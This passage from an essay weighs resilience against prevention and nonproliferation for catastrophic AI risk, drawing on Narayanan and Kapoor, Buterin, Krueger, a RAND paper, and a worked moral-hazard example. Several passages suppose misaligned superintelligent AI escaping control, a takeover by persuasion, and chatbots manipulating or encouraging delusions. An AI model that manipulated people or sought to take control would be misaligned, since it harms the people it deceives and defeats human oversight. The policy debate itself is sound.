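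Kapoor and Narayanan offer a political explanation for the shortage of public money. They argue that resilience needs legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of these. A president can restrict a company's model with one order, and voters may like seeing the company penalised. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in the discussion of Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defence naturally kept up with attack, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encourage.

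### Resilience in place of prevention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw or theft could do enormous damage.

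A 2026 essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best private ones. The essay warns that a government trying to keep capable models from spreading would end up licensing each model and restricting what researchers publish. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

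A delay of a few months would do almost nothing for a utility waiting for an electrical transformer, but it could let thousands of companies repair their software before attackers get the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions might help in the short run, so the practical disagreement is partly about how people would use the time.

The harder disagreement concerns misaligned AI. The pair regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and most of their resilience measures target human misuse. They also cautiously recommend some policies, such as releasing open models, that they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. AI Futures Project replies that the pair's control methods suit the early stage, when AI is close to human level. It thinks people should concentrate on never creating a hostile AI much more capable than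 that. It adds that there is no defence if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned.

The pair predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and this prediction gives some evidence on how weak AI will stay. It may still hold for serious decisions. But AI outdid champion debaters and professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which makes it harder to assume that AI will be no more persuasive than trained humans.

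Krueger (2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers extinction more likely than not, and writes that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and allows that other measures may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. His statement about resilience is true of measures that help only if humanity survives, but respirators and isolated food stores are meant to make extinction less likely. Someone who accepts his estimate could still want respirators as well as a ban, since a ban might fail.

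Another case for resilience appeals to national self-interest. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent AI accidents to reduce the benefits of AI, so the country that handles them best may gain the most. Suppose the first country to get advanced AI gains 100 a year from it and loses 90 a year to accidents, for a net gain of 10. A rival gets the technology three years later but loses 5% less to accidents, for a net gain of 14.5 a year. The rival's total gains overtake the leader's before the end of the leader's tenth year with the technology.

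This argument could persuade a finance ministry that ignores talk of extinction. But in all four of Jackson's scenarios, AI harms stop short of extinction and add up like other costs. A country following his reasoning would prepare for many medium-sized accidents and might see no reason to plan for one attacker that chooses its targets. It might also build more powerful AI sooner, because it expected to cope with the accidents.

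### Resilience as an excuse

Developers, too, could become less careful if they believed society would survive their mistakes. Insurers call this moral hazard, and Sagan's warning about extra guards describes the same effect. Suppose the chance of a serious AI attack is 1% a year and an attack does 100 units of harm. Resilience cuts the harm to 25 in four attacks out of five but does nothing about the fifth, which might be a takeover by persuasion. The expected harm falls from 1 unit a year to 0.4. If developers respond by taking risks that triple the chance of every kind of attack, the expected harm rises to 1.2, more than it was without resilience, and the attacks that resilience can't soften become three times as likely.

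No study has measured whether AI developers behave this way. Buterin's recommendations don't justify it, since he still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and supports alignment research and transparency rules. Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite worry. They think relying on nonproliferation draws attention away from sturdier defences, so the damage would be greater when the restrictions failed.

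A regulator could limit moral hazard by refusing to give developers credit for other people's preparations. It would judge a new model by the harm it could do to a country with no stockpiles, spare transformers or respirators, which is close to the situation most countries are in.
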